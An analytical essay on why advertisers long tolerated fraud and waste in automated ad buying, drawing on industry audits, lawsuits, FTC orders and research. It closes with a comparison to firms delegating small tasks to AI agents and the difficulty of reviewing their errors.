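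The sites' share of spending has since fallen from 15% to about 1%. Excluding connected TV, which has no such sites, the share is about 2%. The shared definition can't explain the whole decline, since ANA's findings had already received wide press coverage, but joint action against waste was clearly possible.

Advertisers' joint action on content led to a lawsuit. The World Federation of Advertisers (WFA) and its members set up the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) in 2019 to develop common standards for "brand safety", or keeping ads away from content that could embarrass the advertiser. In August 2024 Elon Musk's company X sued, claiming that GARM and its members had organised an illegal boycott that cost X billions of dollars. Two days later GARM said it would halt its work because it couldn't afford to fight the case, Webster (2024) reported in *Fortune*.

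In 2026 a judge dismissed the suit because X hadn't shown harm of the kind competition law covers, according to Engadget's *X and an advertising trade group settle a legal dispute*. GARM had already closed because of the cost of defending the case. X appealed, and the two sides settled in July. WFA (2026) promised not to restart GARM or form anything similar.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also objected to joint standards. In September 2025 it approved conditions on the $13.5 billion merger of Omnicom and Interpublic, two of the largest agency groups. FTC (2025) said the aim was to stop Omnicom from denying publishers advertising money because of their political views, unless an individual client asks it to. The conditions also cover decisions based on outside journalistic standards or on a publisher's commitment to diversity. But the FTC's *Decision and Order* specifies that these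 grounds "shall not include fraudulent content".

In April 2026 the FTC and eight states accused three more agency groups, WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, of colluding since 2018 on a common standard against misinformation, partly through GARM. The plaintiffs argued that agencies should have competed to offer clients the best protection. All three settled, and after a similar settlement with Havas, the FTC had orders against all the "Big Six" agencies. WPP neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (2026) contains the same exception for fraudulent content.

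GARM's closure and the FTC's orders concerned what publishers say, not whether their visitors are real. An agency can still refuse to buy from a site because its traffic comes from bots or because ads cover the page. Rejecting an AI-generated news site for failing to meet a third party's journalistic standards would be riskier.

The Omnicom order could also make it harder to share the cost of checking sites. Omnicom may not offer one client's site list to another, even if the list is designed to avoid fraud, but it can still compile its own list of fraudulent sites and apply it for every client. WPP's order restricts sharing only when a list is based on the prohibited grounds. These legal limits can't explain why advertisers tolerated fake traffic in the 2010s, because the lawsuit and the orders came later.

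## Who answered for a wasted dollar

Most companies between an advertiser and a publisher earn more when more money passes through them, and few have to return any of it if an ad reaches nobody. Several hold records that could help expose a bad purchase, but usually none has enough to prove it alone.

ANA's *Programmatic* (2017), the well-known study of fees that only seven advertisers managed to complete, found that 58 cents of each dollar bought ad space and 42 cents went to intermediaries for fees and data. These figures were approximate because ANA had records only from the buying side and estimated what the sellers' platforms took. The amount reaching publishers could have been anywhere from 54 to 61 cents. The share spent on ad space varied much more between individual campaigns, from 30% to 85% before the sellers' fees were deducted.

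The study covered only "disclosed" deals, in which the agency has to tell its client what the ad space cost. In an undisclosed deal, the agency typically buys the space itself and resells it at a markup that the client has no right to see and so can hardly dispute. Some advertisers accept this in return for guaranteed results. In a 2016 survey by ANA and the research firm Forrester, 34% of advertisers had agreed to such a deal, but another 40% didn't know whether they had.

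### Two attempts to trace the money

To follow money to the publisher, an auditor needs records from both buyers and sellers. ISBA's *Programmatic Supply Chain Transparency Study* (2020) describes how hard these were to get for the British audit that left 15% of the money unaccounted for. Fifteen advertisers, including Unilever, Tesco and British Airways, paid for the work, and 12 leading publishers volunteered their revenue figures. Although the companies at both ends wanted an answer, PwC needed more than a year to obtain the data.

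Much of the delay came from getting permission. Up to four companies had to approve the release of one set of records from one part of a supply chain, and some intermediaries weren't sure whose approval they needed. The 15 advertisers used nearly 300 routes to reach the 12 publishers. When the data arrived, one company had written dates as 11.01.20 and another as a string of 13 digits.

PwC found 267 million impressions that the advertisers had bought from these publishers, but could match only 31 million, or 12%, between the buyers' and sellers' records. The famous 15% is the share of the money spent on those 31 million that was missing. PwC couldn't follow the money spent on the other 236 million at all.

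These were also some of Britain's best-known publishers. They received only 19% of the advertisers' impressions, and the average advertiser's ads ran on 40,524 websites. PwC therefore traced only about 2% of the impressions the advertisers bought.

The table shows how companies split an average pound on the routes PwC could trace. The last column is a rough guide to what each company could notice.

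| Recipient | Pence | How it earns money | What it could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 7 | Fixed fee or commission | Odd results in a client's reports |
| Buying platform | 8 | Percentage of spending | Strange patterns in bids and prices |
| Data, verification and ad-serving firms | 10 | Fees for their services | Signs of bots, ads out of view |
| Unknown | 15 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Selling platform | 8 | Percentage of sales | Sellers with suspicious traffic |
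| Other sellers' technology | 1 | Percentage of publisher revenue | Irregularities in the auction |
| Publisher | 51 | Sale of ad space | Where its visitors come from |

Publishers know the most about their visitors, but dishonest publishers also gain the most from inventing them. An agency on commission loses income if it tells a client to stop buying. Verification firms have less reason to keep quiet about fraud in general, but they have an obvious reason not to publicise the bots they missed.

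PwC found the missing 15% by comparing the winning bids in the buying platforms' records with the revenue in the selling platforms' records. The missing share ranged from nothing on some routes to 86% on the worst. Two companies could investigate such a difference by comparing their accounts, but somebody has to make them. Publishers had the right to audit their selling platforms but rarely used it. In PwC's data, those platforms' fees averaged about 14% of publishers' revenue, compared with about 12% in the contracts, though the platforms may have corrected some of the difference later.

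British trade bodies then spent nearly two years writing a standard permission letter and a list of the data that each company should supply. With these documents, ISBA's *Second Programmatic Supply Chain Transparency Study*, published in January 2023, took nine months instead of 18. PwC matched 58% of impressions between the buying and selling platforms, and the unexplained share of the money fell to 3%. In private marketplaces, where publishers invite selected buyers to bid, it was below 1%. Much of the original 15% may therefore have come from bad record-keeping rather than theft.

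Sam Tomlinson, who led the work at PwC, warned in WARC against assuming that the whole market had improved this much. The second audit again covered premium advertisers and publishers, and still took nearly twice as long as he had hoped. Critics quoted by the trade publication Mi3 pointed out that the companies still couldn't match 96% of impressions from one end of the chain to the other.

### Why expelling cheats can backfire

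Better records help an advertiser find a bad publisher, but the ad network, which sells space on many websites as a package, usually decides what to do about it. Wilbur and Zhu showed that a search engine could sometimes earn more by policing fraud less. Chen and colleagues later modeled a network that can discourage fraud by making its filter stricter or by paying publishers less.

The model has three stages.

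1. The network decides how strict its filter should be and how much to pay for each impression. It also guesses which publishers are dishonest, sometimes wrongly, and can treat them differently.
2. Honest publishers decide whether to join. Dishonest ones decide how many fakes to produce.
3. Advertisers estimate what share of the impressions on their bill were real, and adjust what they are willing to pay.

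Let *p* be the payment for each impression, *s* the share of fakes that the filter catches, *w* the penalty for each fake caught (as a multiple of *p*) and *c* a measure of how expensive fakes are to produce. According to the supplement to the paper by Chen and colleagues, a dishonest publisher earns most by producing this number of fakes:

*x* = *p* × (1 − *s* × (1 + *w*)) / (2*c*)

Higher pay therefore encourages fraud, and a stricter filter discourages it. But the network can't simply cut pay and tighten the filter, because both changes reduce the earnings of honest publishers, who may leave.

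An invented example shows how expelling dishonest publishers can lead to more fraud. A network has ten dishonest publishers, each of which would produce 100 fakes a day if there were no filter. The penalty is 5% of the payment. With a filter that catches 80% of fakes, each publisher produces only 16 a day, or 160 in total, and advertisers are billed for the 32 that the filter misses.

The network now expels five of the ten dishonest publishers. With fewer fakes to catch, its strict filter blocks many real impressions for little benefit, so the network relaxes it to catch 60% of fakes. The remaining five publishers respond by producing 37 fakes each, or 185 in total, and 74 get through. Advertisers now pay for more than twice as many fakes as they did before the expulsions. If the network also raises its payments, the dishonest publishers will produce still more.

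It is unclear how far a real network would relax its filter, and the paper concludes only that removing dishonest publishers sometimes fails to reduce fraud. A network that expelled them and kept its filter just as strict would have less fraud, but that may not be the most profitable choice. In one of the supplement's numerical examples, the network makes the most profit by catching 76% of fakes from publishers it thinks are honest and 83% from those it suspects. Catching a little over 95% would leave nobody with a reason to cheat, but it would also block more real traffic.

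The model includes no data from real networks, and one of its assumptions favors them. It assumes that advertisers can estimate the overall share of real impressions and will pay less when that share falls, which gives the network a good reason to control fraud. Many real advertisers can't make that estimate, and the less they notice, the less a network loses by letting fake impressions through. In the George Mason University article, Min Chen advises advertisers not to rely solely on a network's own reports.

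### When the network's own code makes the clicks

In Chen's model, publishers commit the fraud and the network polices it. *When Ad Networks Misbehave* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found ad networks in China inflating the figures themselves. The paper studied "splash ads", which fill a phone's screen when an app opens. Some invite the user to shake the phone to visit the advertiser's page, and the network counts the shake as a sign of interest.

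Ad networks usually supply the code that does this, and app developers build it into their apps. The code shows the ad, reads the phone's motion sensors, determines whether the user shook the phone, opens the advertiser's page and reports the result to the network for billing. In one Wi-Fi app that used Baidu's ad code, the threshold for a shake was so low that ads opened while the phone lay still on a table.

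The behaviour was hard to study because the ads often didn't appear on the simulated phones that researchers use to test apps in bulk. The study's simulation copied a real phone's technical details, then added invented contacts, installed apps and signs of everyday use. It caught 96 of 100 apps already known to open ads by themselves, compared with 18 without the signs of use. Withholding ads from simulated phones makes an advertiser's own tests unreliable, but it doesn't prove dishonesty, since an honest network would also want to avoid showing ads to machines.

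The researchers then tested 31,823 apps from four Chinese app stores, opening each one every five minutes for a day. Between 1.7% and 5% of the apps in each store opened ads without a deliberate action by the user. Security experts examined the code of 100 of these apps and found that the ad network's code, not the developer's, was the cause in every case, so an advertiser that blamed the apps would have blamed the wrong companies. The documentation gave no sign that developers could change the relevant settings.

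Networks had little to fear from a dispute, because their code typically didn't keep the motion data an advertiser would need to show that a particular user never shook the phone. Even so, one large advertiser noticed inconsistencies in its figures and investigated with the researchers. Two leading networks acknowledged the behaviour, and one returned about 4 million yuan (roughly $600,000), or 18% of what the advertiser had paid that network during the period.

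Other companies reacted less strongly. Kuaishou, a video company whose apps some of these ads promoted, was unusually frank. It acknowledged the problem but told the researchers that the impact was within an acceptable range.

The results cover one ad format on Android phones in China, so the percentages don't apply to web advertising elsewhere. The researchers also judged ads by thresholds from a Chinese technical standard and didn't ask users whether they had meant to open the ads. The refund is stronger evidence, because a network is unlikely to return 18% of its fees over a harmless disagreement.

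### Bad news inside the company

Suppose a marketing manager discovers that $100,000 of last year's budget went to ads shown to bots. Reporting it would help the company, but the manager would have to explain why nobody had noticed and might get $100,000 less to spend next year.

Gordon and colleagues, in a review of how advertisers organise themselves, report that finance chiefs often set the marketing budget and that many believe marketers should be able to measure what each ad earns. Lewis and Rao's experiments showed that measuring this is often impossible. A manager who still has to produce a number may choose campaigns that generate impressive ones, such as showing ads to recent visitors to the company's website, many of whom would have bought anyway.

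Managers may also hire outside consultants so that someone else takes the blame if results are poor or impossible to measure. This protects the manager even if the consultants find nothing useful.

Many companies ask their agencies to evaluate the agencies' own work. An agency that reports a lot of fraud may persuade its client to spend less, which would reduce the agency's commission. The same conflict of interest arose when some agencies received secret rebates from sellers, and when verification firms reported on their own accuracy.

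Gordon and colleagues explain these incentives but don't measure how often people act on them. In one survey they cite, 95% of marketing executives said that digital media had to become more reliable, but only 21% had cut their spending because of inaccurate, questionable or false reporting.

### Employees and outside managers

If incentives matter this much, companies should get different results depending on who does the checking. Benjamin Edelman and Wesley Brandi tested this in 2015 in affiliate marketing, where a merchant pays other websites a commission for sending it customers. A dishonest affiliate can secretly plant a tracking file in someone's browser, then collect a commission if that person happens to buy from the merchant.

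Some merchants have their own marketing staff supervise affiliates, and others hire outside specialists. According to a summary by Gordon and colleagues, the specialists were better at punishing clear violations of the merchant's rules, while in-house staff were better at punishing borderline ones.

Expertise probably explains the specialists' advantage, since someone who supervises affiliates all day will recognise more tricks. In borderline cases, the decision to expel an affiliate depends more on how much the reviewer wants to act. A questionable affiliate still appears to bring in sales, and an outside manager whose pay depends on those sales loses money by expelling it. An employee is more likely to ask whether the merchant is getting anything for its commission.

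This is some of the most direct evidence on human review in online advertising, though it compares two groups of human reviewers rather than humans and software. The suppliers were also few enough to investigate, and the commissions on sales were worth far more than half a cent. Under those conditions, reviewers did catch cheats, and it mattered who employed the reviewers.

Advertisers have brought more work in-house. In ANA surveys that Gordon and colleagues cite, 78% of large advertisers had an in-house agency in 2018, up from 42% in 2008. But 90% of those companies still used outside agencies.

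### Getting the money back

An advertiser that finds fraud still has to persuade someone to repay it. Exchanges such as AppNexus and PubMatic promised refunds or credits. Google promised on its public pages to protect advertisers from fraud, but its position on refunds was less clear. Internal messages that became evidence in a 2017 lawsuit by AdTrader, an advertising company, indicated that Google took money back from publishers for fraudulent traffic but had no internal system for returning it to advertisers. According to Gordon and colleagues, the same filings indicated that Google's contracts with advertisers didn't require refunds.

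These filings describe one company at one time, and Google also removes some fraudulent traffic before charging for it. But the arrangement in the filings would punish a dishonest publisher without compensating the defrauded advertiser. An advertiser that won't get its money back has much less reason to look for fraud.

Refunds are also hard to collect once the fraudster has been paid and disappeared. Edelman (2009), in *Deterring Online Advertising Fraud Through Optimal Payment in Arrears*, proposed paying partners later. If a fraud takes three months to discover and the network pays every month, the culprit may already have collected most of the money. Paying four months late would let the network withhold all of it. Honest publishers would have to wait just as long, which is hard on small websites.

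Criminal punishment has been rare. The first charges for ad fraud, in the 3ve and Methbot indictment of 2018, came about eight years after automated auctions reached substantial volume and named only eight people. Gordon and colleagues cite 2019 estimates of ad fraud that start at $6.5 billion, roughly a thousand times the $7 million that Methbot's operator went to prison for stealing.

Fraudsters often worked from other countries, which made them harder to prosecute. They also had numerous victims, many of whom lost too little to justify a case of their own. The usual risk for a fraudster was that a network would find the fake traffic and close the account.

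### Have better contracts fixed this?

Advertisers now have more power to find out what happened to their money. In 2017, ANA's *New Study Shows Effective Programmatic Ad Buys Remain Elusive* urged them to write data ownership, audit rights and the disclosure of outside fees into their contracts. The share of advertisers with undisclosed deals had already fallen from 34% in the 2016 survey to 19% in ANA's *Marketers Expanding In-House Capabilities For Programmatic Buying*.

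ANA (2025) reported that half of the participants in its benchmark had direct contracts with their suppliers by the third quarter of 2025. The share of impressions that software couldn't measure had dropped from 28% to 9.2%, which ANA presented as progress in connected TV. Fees also seem to have fallen. In the second quarter of 2026, platform fees took 27.2% of the money that reached the buying platforms. If agencies still take about 6 cents of each dollar first, platform fees take about 26 of the remaining 94 cents, for a total of around 32 cents. The total in 2017 was 42 cents, though the two studies used different methods.

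These improvements are real and weaken the claim that advertisers can't find out where their money goes. They are less convincing as evidence about the whole market, since even among the benchmark's volunteers, half still lacked direct contracts.

A right to see the records also doesn't require anyone to read them or to pay for any fraud or waste found in them. The 4 million yuan refund came only after an advertiser noticed that its figures looked wrong and researchers helped it find out why.

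## What happened when advertisers looked

In 2017 three well-known companies cut back their automated advertising and noticed no harm. JPMorgan Chase dropped almost 99% of the websites that carried its ads, Procter & Gamble cut about $200 million from its digital advertising, and Uber cut two thirds of a $150 million budget. These cases show that large advertisers could examine their ads and act on what they found. They are weaker evidence of how much money had been wasted, because a company that can't measure the effect of its ads learns little from seeing no change when they stop.

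### One person and 12,000 websites

In early 2017 JPMorgan Chase's ads ran on about 400,000 websites a month. One, "Hillary 4 Prison", showed the bank's ad under a headline about Satanists running Hollywood. The bank learned of it from the *New York Times*, according to Quartz.

The bank's staff found that only 12,000 of the 400,000 sites, or 3%, had led to any activity beyond an impression, according to WARC's summary of the *Times* story. An employee then opened all 12,000 and rejected 7,000 that didn't meet the bank's requirements, leaving 5,000. Ladders, a careers site, says the employee was an intern and the job took 30 days. Working eight hours each weekday, the intern would have had about 50 seconds per site. But WARC says the 30 days were the period the bank used for its count of sites with activity, so the intern may have had more or less time.

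The click count removed far more sites than the intern did, but it was a crude test. People click on roughly 0.2% of display ads, so a site that showed 100 of the bank's ads to real readers had an 82% chance of getting no clicks. Many of the 388,000 sites that failed may just have been small, and a site whose bots clicked on ads would have passed. The intern then rejected 58% of the sites that passed, but was looking for controversial pages, so that figure isn't an estimate of how many sites had fake visitors.

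A few days after the cut, Kristin Lemkau, the bank's chief marketing officer, said that its performance measures hadn't deteriorated. Marketing Dive reported that the cost of the impressions and the visibility of the ads had changed little. Since a buyer knows exactly what it pays, the steady price suggests that one big advertiser could keep to approved sites without paying noticeably more, at least at first. A few days of steady figures can't show whether sales suffered. Lewis and Rao found that even experiments on more than a million people often fail to settle that question.

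Six months later the bank was using about 10,000 sites, according to Digiday's *After cutting back site list in March*. The ad-tracking firm MediaRadar found that the number rose by half in May but by only 6% between July and August. Ken Van Every, of the buying platform DataXu, suspected that publishers had asked the bank to add them. The longer list was still only 2.5% of the original number of sites.

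The bank's new system failed publicly once. The bank had banned its ads from Zero Hedge, a controversial finance blog, but in August one appeared on the blog's UK edition, near a headline with a pun about Jews being gassed. An outside company, Dianomi, had placed the ad. Its chief executive told Quartz the company hadn't updated the UK list because that edition sent so little traffic. The bank removed the ads after Quartz asked about them, so a journalist had again found the problem first. The bank said it bought nearly all its other automated ads itself to enforce its list.

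### Procter & Gamble moves its money

P&G also shortened its list of sites from thousands to hundreds, with no discernible harm to sales, according to AdExchanger's *Pritchard's Progress* (2017). Marc Pritchard, P&G's chief brand officer, said the company had cut spending because it couldn't be sure that its ads would stay out of the wrong places. Jon Moeller, then the finance chief, also cited fraud, saying P&G didn't need to pay for ads "seen by a bot and not a person", according to Marketing Dive.

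In one quarter P&G spent $140 million less on digital ads, and its sales still grew by 2%. Cavale (2018) reported for Reuters that the company had moved the money into television, audio and e-commerce, among other things, and that its total advertising bill fell only from $7.2 billion to $7.1 billion. The sales growth therefore doesn't prove that the digital ads were useless.

The effect on sales would have been hard to see even if P&G had kept the whole $200 million. If advertising generates a tenth of P&G's sales and every advertising dollar contributes equally, cutting the $200 million, which is less than 3% of the advertising bill, would lower sales by about 0.3%. A rival's price cut could easily hide a change that small. P&G would have seen much the same sales figures whether the ads were worthless or quite good.

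P&G also reached 10% more people in 2017 than the year before. AdExchanger's *Procter & Gamble Plans To Keep Slashing Marketing Costs* (2018) attributed this to better targeting and better relationships with media companies. Adweek (2018) described it in a headline as marketing that was 10% more effective, but reach counts people, not purchases. Pritchard's own explanation was that P&G's digital ads had been reaching too few people too many times. Spreading the same ads over more people raises reach even if bot traffic stays the same.

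Much of P&G's cut came from big media companies rather than obscure websites. P&G reduced its spending with several of them by 20% to 50% after data showed that people looked at a mobile newsfeed ad for an average of 1.7 seconds.

The number of sites seems to have recovered quickly too. According to Campaign Asia, MediaRadar found that P&G had cut the number of sites it advertised on by 69.7% in April 2017, but by June it was using only 7% fewer than a year earlier. These weren't all the same sites, since only 922 of an earlier 1,565 remained after the cut. I find this hard to reconcile with a list in the hundreds, unless P&G and MediaRadar were counting different things.

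P&G's biggest saving in 2017 came from agency fees and production costs, which are billed by invoice. It cut its number of agencies from 6,000 to 2,500 and saved $750 million on these costs, nearly four times the amount it cut from digital ad spending.

### Uber switches off two thirds

Uber's discovery also began with a political embarrassment, when the activist group Sleeping Giants drew attention to its ads on the far-right website Breitbart. Uber blocked the site, but its ads kept appearing there. Rowe (2021), in *How Uber's Ad Fraud Lawsuit Highlights a Billion-Dollar Brand Problem*, recounts that the company then paused a tenth of its advertising, expecting to lose a lot of new users, and kept cutting when that didn't happen.

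Kevin Frisch, who ran this kind of marketing at Uber, later said on a podcast that the company had cut $100 million of its $150 million in annual spending and seen basically no change in how many riders installed the app. Birmingham quotes his account in *How Uber Learned It Had A Huge Ad Fraud Problem*.

Uber's experience is better evidence than P&G's steady sales. An app company can count installs as they happen, and Uber removed most of its ads instead of a small fraction. If the ads it cut had brought in installs at, say, $10 each, Uber should have lost ten million installs a year. But this account is one executive's recollection, and Uber had no control group. Uber was also famous by then, so other publicity might have made up for some lost installs.

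The result also doesn't show how much of the $100 million was fraud, because real people may have seen the ads and installed an app they would have installed anyway. But a source at Uber told Business Insider (*Uber is suing an ad agency for click fraud*) that the downloads reported by Fetch, the agency that bought the ads, didn't seem to change when Uber cut back on advertising. That points to false claims, since downloads that continue after the ads stop were probably wrongly credited to them.

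Fetch was supposed to earn money only when an ad led to a download, an arrangement close to the remedy Schneier had recommended for click fraud. This arrangement didn't protect Uber because someone still had to decide which ad had caused which download. In a later lawsuit, Uber accused ad networks of using pop-ups and automatic redirects to claim credit for downloads.

Recovering the money was harder than turning off the ads. Uber sued Fetch in 2017 and dropped the case in late 2018, while Fetch sued Uber over unpaid invoices. Uber then sued five of the networks Fetch had used, and AdExchanger noted that roughly 100 other companies involved were unknown. Another network, Phunware, had sued Uber for $3 million in unpaid bills, and Uber countered with a fraud claim for up to $17 million. Uber's lawyers, Reed Smith (2021), announced a multimillion-dollar victory in that case more than three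 years after it began. Few advertisers could afford to pursue their suppliers for so long.

### A lesson that few firms copied

eBay stopped the ads on its own name without any scandal. Its decision rested on experiments that Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2014), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, describe. Only 11% of similarly placed firms followed, as Rao and Simonov found.

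To estimate that figure, Rao and Simonov compared 395 firms that rarely faced rival ads on their own names with 145 that usually did. eBay's result applied only to the first group, because a company that stops advertising where rivals are bidding can lose visitors to those rivals. Both groups had been buying more ads on their own names until the press reported eBay's results in March 2013. The growth then stopped in the first group and continued in the second. Nearly all of the difference came from firms that stopped these ads completely, as eBay had.

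Some of the other firms had good reasons to keep advertising on their own names. When a brand stopped doing so, the chance of a rival's ad appearing rose by more than ten percentage points in 31% of cases. Firms facing this threat were less likely to react to eBay's news. The car website Edmunds lost half of its paid traffic when it stopped advertising on its own name, according to Gordon and colleagues.

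A firm that wasn't sure could have run its own test by pausing the ads for a while in the ordinary bidding screen, which required no programming. Rao and Simonov looked for such tests by counting how often a firm's advertising on its own name rose or fell by 50 percentage points or more from one week to the next. This happened in about 2% of weeks, and they detected no increase after the publicity.

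Not testing is harder to excuse, since the figures marketers normally see for these ads are so misleading. Earlier research that Rao and Simonov cite found that, with no rivals present, an ad on a company's own name raised the chance of a visit by 1.4 percentage points. A simple comparison would have put the increase at 40 points.

Rao and Simonov suggest that the explanation may lie in who would have to run the test. Marketing managers have reasons to avoid bad news about their own spending, but a finance chief could search for the company's name online, see that no rivals were advertising and have the ads switched off. This is a plausible guess, but bidding data don't show motives.

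### Why embarrassment brought people back

In March 2017 ads from major brands appeared beside YouTube videos that supported terrorism, and many advertisers left the platform. JPMorgan Chase was one of them and planned to return only with a list of 1,000 "human-checked" channels, according to AdExchanger's *JPMorgan Chase Takes Brand Safety Into Its Own Hands*.

By December most of the advertisers that left had come back, Axios reported. Google had given them more control over where their ads ran and promised to respond within two hours to reports of bad content. In January 2018 YouTube announced human review and stricter rules on who could carry ads. Video makers would need 1,000 followers and 4,000 hours of viewing in a year, Fortune (2018) reported. Google made these changes even though financial analysts saw no effect on YouTube's revenue. By MediaRadar's count, 82% of YouTube's 50 biggest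 advertisers had renewed their spending by early 2018, according to Business Insider.

P&G stopped advertising on YouTube for more than a year. It had once advertised on about three million channels, but Star Tribune's *P&G ends its YouTube advertising boycott, but with a catch* reported that it would now use fewer than 10,000, and only videos it had reviewed and approved. In Communicate Online's *Why P&G is ending its YouTube boycott after more than a year*, an industry insider said that both software and people were checking the channels. P&G had reason to be careful, because a week earlier CNN had found ads from more than 300 advertisers on YouTube videos that promoted white supremacy, paedophilia and other extreme positions.

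P&G handled fraud differently. Pritchard wanted Facebook, Google and other sellers to adopt common measurement standards, let outside firms track the ads and have an industry body audit their methods. None of this involved a person looking at an ad. Other advertisers mostly responded to fraud by buying filters.

Part of the reason is that a person can recognise an extremist video in seconds but can't recognise a well-made bot. That doesn't explain why so few advertisers looked for websites that were mostly ads, even though those sites are just as easy to recognise. The size of the loss probably mattered too.

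Suppose an advertiser spreads $1 million evenly across 400,000 sites, so that each gets $2.50. If one site in ten is worthless and a reviewer spots half of those, checking a site saves 12.5 cents on average. Each check costs about 60 cents, so checking for waste isn't worthwhile. But suppose one site in 10,000 would cause a scandal costing the company $100,000, and the reviewer again catches half. A check then saves $5 on average, more than eight times its cost.

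The scandal figures are invented, but an advertiser can't waste more on a site than it spends there, while half a cent's worth of advertising can cause a scandal of any size. An advertiser worried about its reputation therefore has reason to check even the smallest sites, which are the least worth checking for waste.

*Companies inadvertently fund online misinformation despite consumer backlash* (Ahmad, Sen and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment suggesting that customers do care where a company's ads appear. About 4,000 Americans were offered a gift card from a company of their choice. Those who then learned that the company's ads had recently appeared on misinformation websites were 13 percentage points more likely to switch to another card than people in the control group, of whom 4% switched. Switching gift cards is easy, and customers rarely receive such information in real life,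 so companies' actual losses may be much smaller.

### Executives who didn't know

In the same study, Ahmad and colleagues combined ratings of 5,485 websites, 1,276 of which published misinformation, with records of the ads that ran on them between 2019 and 2021. Depending on the industry, between 46% and 82% of advertisers had ads on at least one misinformation site.

Automated buying made advertising on misinformation sites far more common. Among the 100 most active advertisers each year, 79.8% of those using digital ad platforms in a given week appeared on a misinformation site that week, compared with 7.74% of those that weren't. Companies that use platforms may differ in other ways, such as advertising on more sites, but a large gap remained after Ahmad and colleagues allowed for industry and trends over time. The figures also don't distinguish a company that appeared once from one that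 appeared a thousand times.

Ahmad and colleagues then surveyed executives and managers who had attended executive education programmes. Most didn't know their company's ads appeared on such sites, and they strongly preferred to avoid them. Those who were unaware and unsure became more interested in a platform tool for avoiding the sites after learning how platforms spread ads to these sites.

People may exaggerate their objections to misinformation when academics ask. Even so, the survey suggests that advertisers who seemed to tolerate bad placements often didn't know about them. JPMorgan Chase fits this description, since it spent heavily on automated ads for years and then acted quickly once a reporter told it where one had run. But ignorance doesn't excuse every advertiser, because they could ask for lists of the sites they used. In ANA's survey, fewer than half even tracked how many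 sites there were.

### The waste that advertisers did cut

The fall in spending on made-for-advertising sites is the strongest evidence that advertisers' tolerance could change. These sites are full of ads but seldom scandalous, so they cost advertisers money without embarrassing them. In ANA's 2023 study, they received 15% of participants' spending. ANA reported that their share was down to 0.39% by the third quarter of 2025.

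The comparison slightly exaggerates the fall, because only the 2025 figure includes connected TV, which accounted for 45.6% of spending. Without connected TV, the 2025 share would be about 0.7%, still a fall of 95%. ANA's figures for 2025 are also inconsistent, though not in a way that changes the overall picture. In November it said the share had halved since the previous quarter, but ANA (2026) later said it had stayed between 0.4% and 0.6% all year.

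ANA published its first findings in June 2023, but many marketers still hadn't heard of made-for-advertising sites months later, according to AdExchanger. Bill Duggan of ANA concluded that "we can't simply drop a report" and called for training and webinars. ANA attributed most of the rise in TrueAdSpend between 2023 and early 2025 to the decline of made-for-advertising sites.

I suspect the main reason blocking made-for-advertising sites worked, when eBay's example persuaded so few firms, is that it required much less of marketing managers. Stopping ads on searches for a company's own name means spending less and perhaps admitting that years of good figures were wrong. A manager who blocks made-for-advertising sites can spend the same budget elsewhere and report an improvement. Nobody has to measure how the ads affect sales. Nor does anyone have to check every site, because once someone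 has identified the worst ones, software can exclude them for every client.

The ANA measured the decline among volunteers, so other advertisers may have changed less. The decline has also partly reversed. The share rose to 1.1% in early 2026, perhaps because the advertisers that joined that quarter had more of these sites to remove.

Another possible cause is AI-generated junk, which ANA treats as a growing type of made-for-advertising content. In an analysis published by TAG (2026), 0.05% of traffic to these pages was invalid, compared with 0.32% for clean pages, and 77.2% of their ads came into view, compared with 74.9%. An advertiser that relied on these two measures would prefer the junk pages, although their ads cost more, at $7.08 per thousand good impressions instead of $6.15.

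DecryptAds, a firm that studies ad supply chains, found more than 2,100 AI-generated recipe sites with made-up author profiles, according to AdExchanger. Our recipe page now competes with sites like these. A person might notice that an author doesn't exist, but checking for bots and visible ads wouldn't reveal it.

### The better half and the rest

Advertisers still get very different results from the same market. In the first quarter of 2026, the better half of ANA's participants turned 54.0% of their spending into good impressions, compared with 32.1% for the other half. That is a difference of $219,000 on a budget of $1 million.

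Most of this gap comes from ads that the software couldn't measure, which account for 13.3 of the 21.9 percentage points in ANA's breakdown. Ads that stayed out of view account for another 6.7 points, and intermediaries' fees for only 2.4. The weaker half lost slightly less to detected bots, at 0.2% of spending against 0.5%, and slightly less to made-for-advertising sites, so the better half's advantage didn't come from avoiding the kind of fraud that software detects.

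ANA describes the gap between the higher- and lower-scoring halves of advertisers as increasingly structural and says that better advertisers actively manage what they buy. They may well do so, but ANA sorts advertisers by their results, so one half has to come out ahead. If the results followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 14 points, the two halves would differ by about 22 points on average, even if luck were the only cause.

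The gap was also large in the quarters before and after, at 19.2 and 21.2 points, but different companies could be in the better half each time. It would be more useful to know what share of advertisers stay in the same half from one quarter to the next. If most do, their results probably reflect how they buy, but if they keep changing places, much of the gap is chance.

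## Whether the same conditions hold for work given to AI agents

Firms now hand whole tasks to AI agents, which use tools to carry out several steps without a person approving each one. An agent might read a customer's complaint, look up the order and pay a refund. The history of ad buying suggests that firms will accept losses from such work when each action is small, actions far outnumber the people who could check them, nobody can trace a result back to an action, several companies share the responsibility, and rivals delegate too.

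Automated ad buying met all five conditions at once, so its history can't show which of them mattered most, or whether three would have been enough. It also doesn't suggest that firms will accept every loss, since the participants in ANA's studies largely stopped buying ads on made-for-advertising sites.

### Which work resembles an ad impression

Customer service comes close to advertising in how little is at stake in each action, since a wrong answer or a mistaken refund usually costs a few dollars. Most research summaries matter even less because people only skim them, though one occasionally informs a decision to buy a company. In purchasing, the firm knows the size of an order beforehand, so it can let an agent buy printer paper and leave forklift trucks to a person. Coding is less like advertising because the size of a change is a poor guide to the damage it can do, and a one-line edit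 may correct a spelling mistake or stop a shop from taking payments.

Human review is more practical for agents' work than it was for advertising. Reading an agent's reply and the order behind it might take five minutes, which costs $1.50 at the $18 hourly wage used for ads. Checking 10,000 replies a month would take 833 hours, or about five full-time employees. The average advertiser in ANA's 2023 study would have needed more than 500 people to look at each impression for one second. Large purchases are few enough for people to approve individually. Code is harder to review because agents can write it faster than people can read it. Research summaries may be the hardest, because checking one properly means reading the original, which the agent was supposed to make unnecessary.

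How easily a firm can trace a bad result depends on who suffers from it. A customer who is overcharged by an agent will complain, much as a cardholder does. A customer who receives too large a refund probably won't, and one who gets a useless answer may just shop elsewhere. Faulty code often produces an error message, and the record of changes shows which edit caused it, but a security hole can go unnoticed for years. A buyer can see the price an agent paid, but not the better supplier it overlooked. Someone reading a research summary can't tell that the agent left out a fact, and if a decision based on the summary turns out badly, there will be many other possible reasons.

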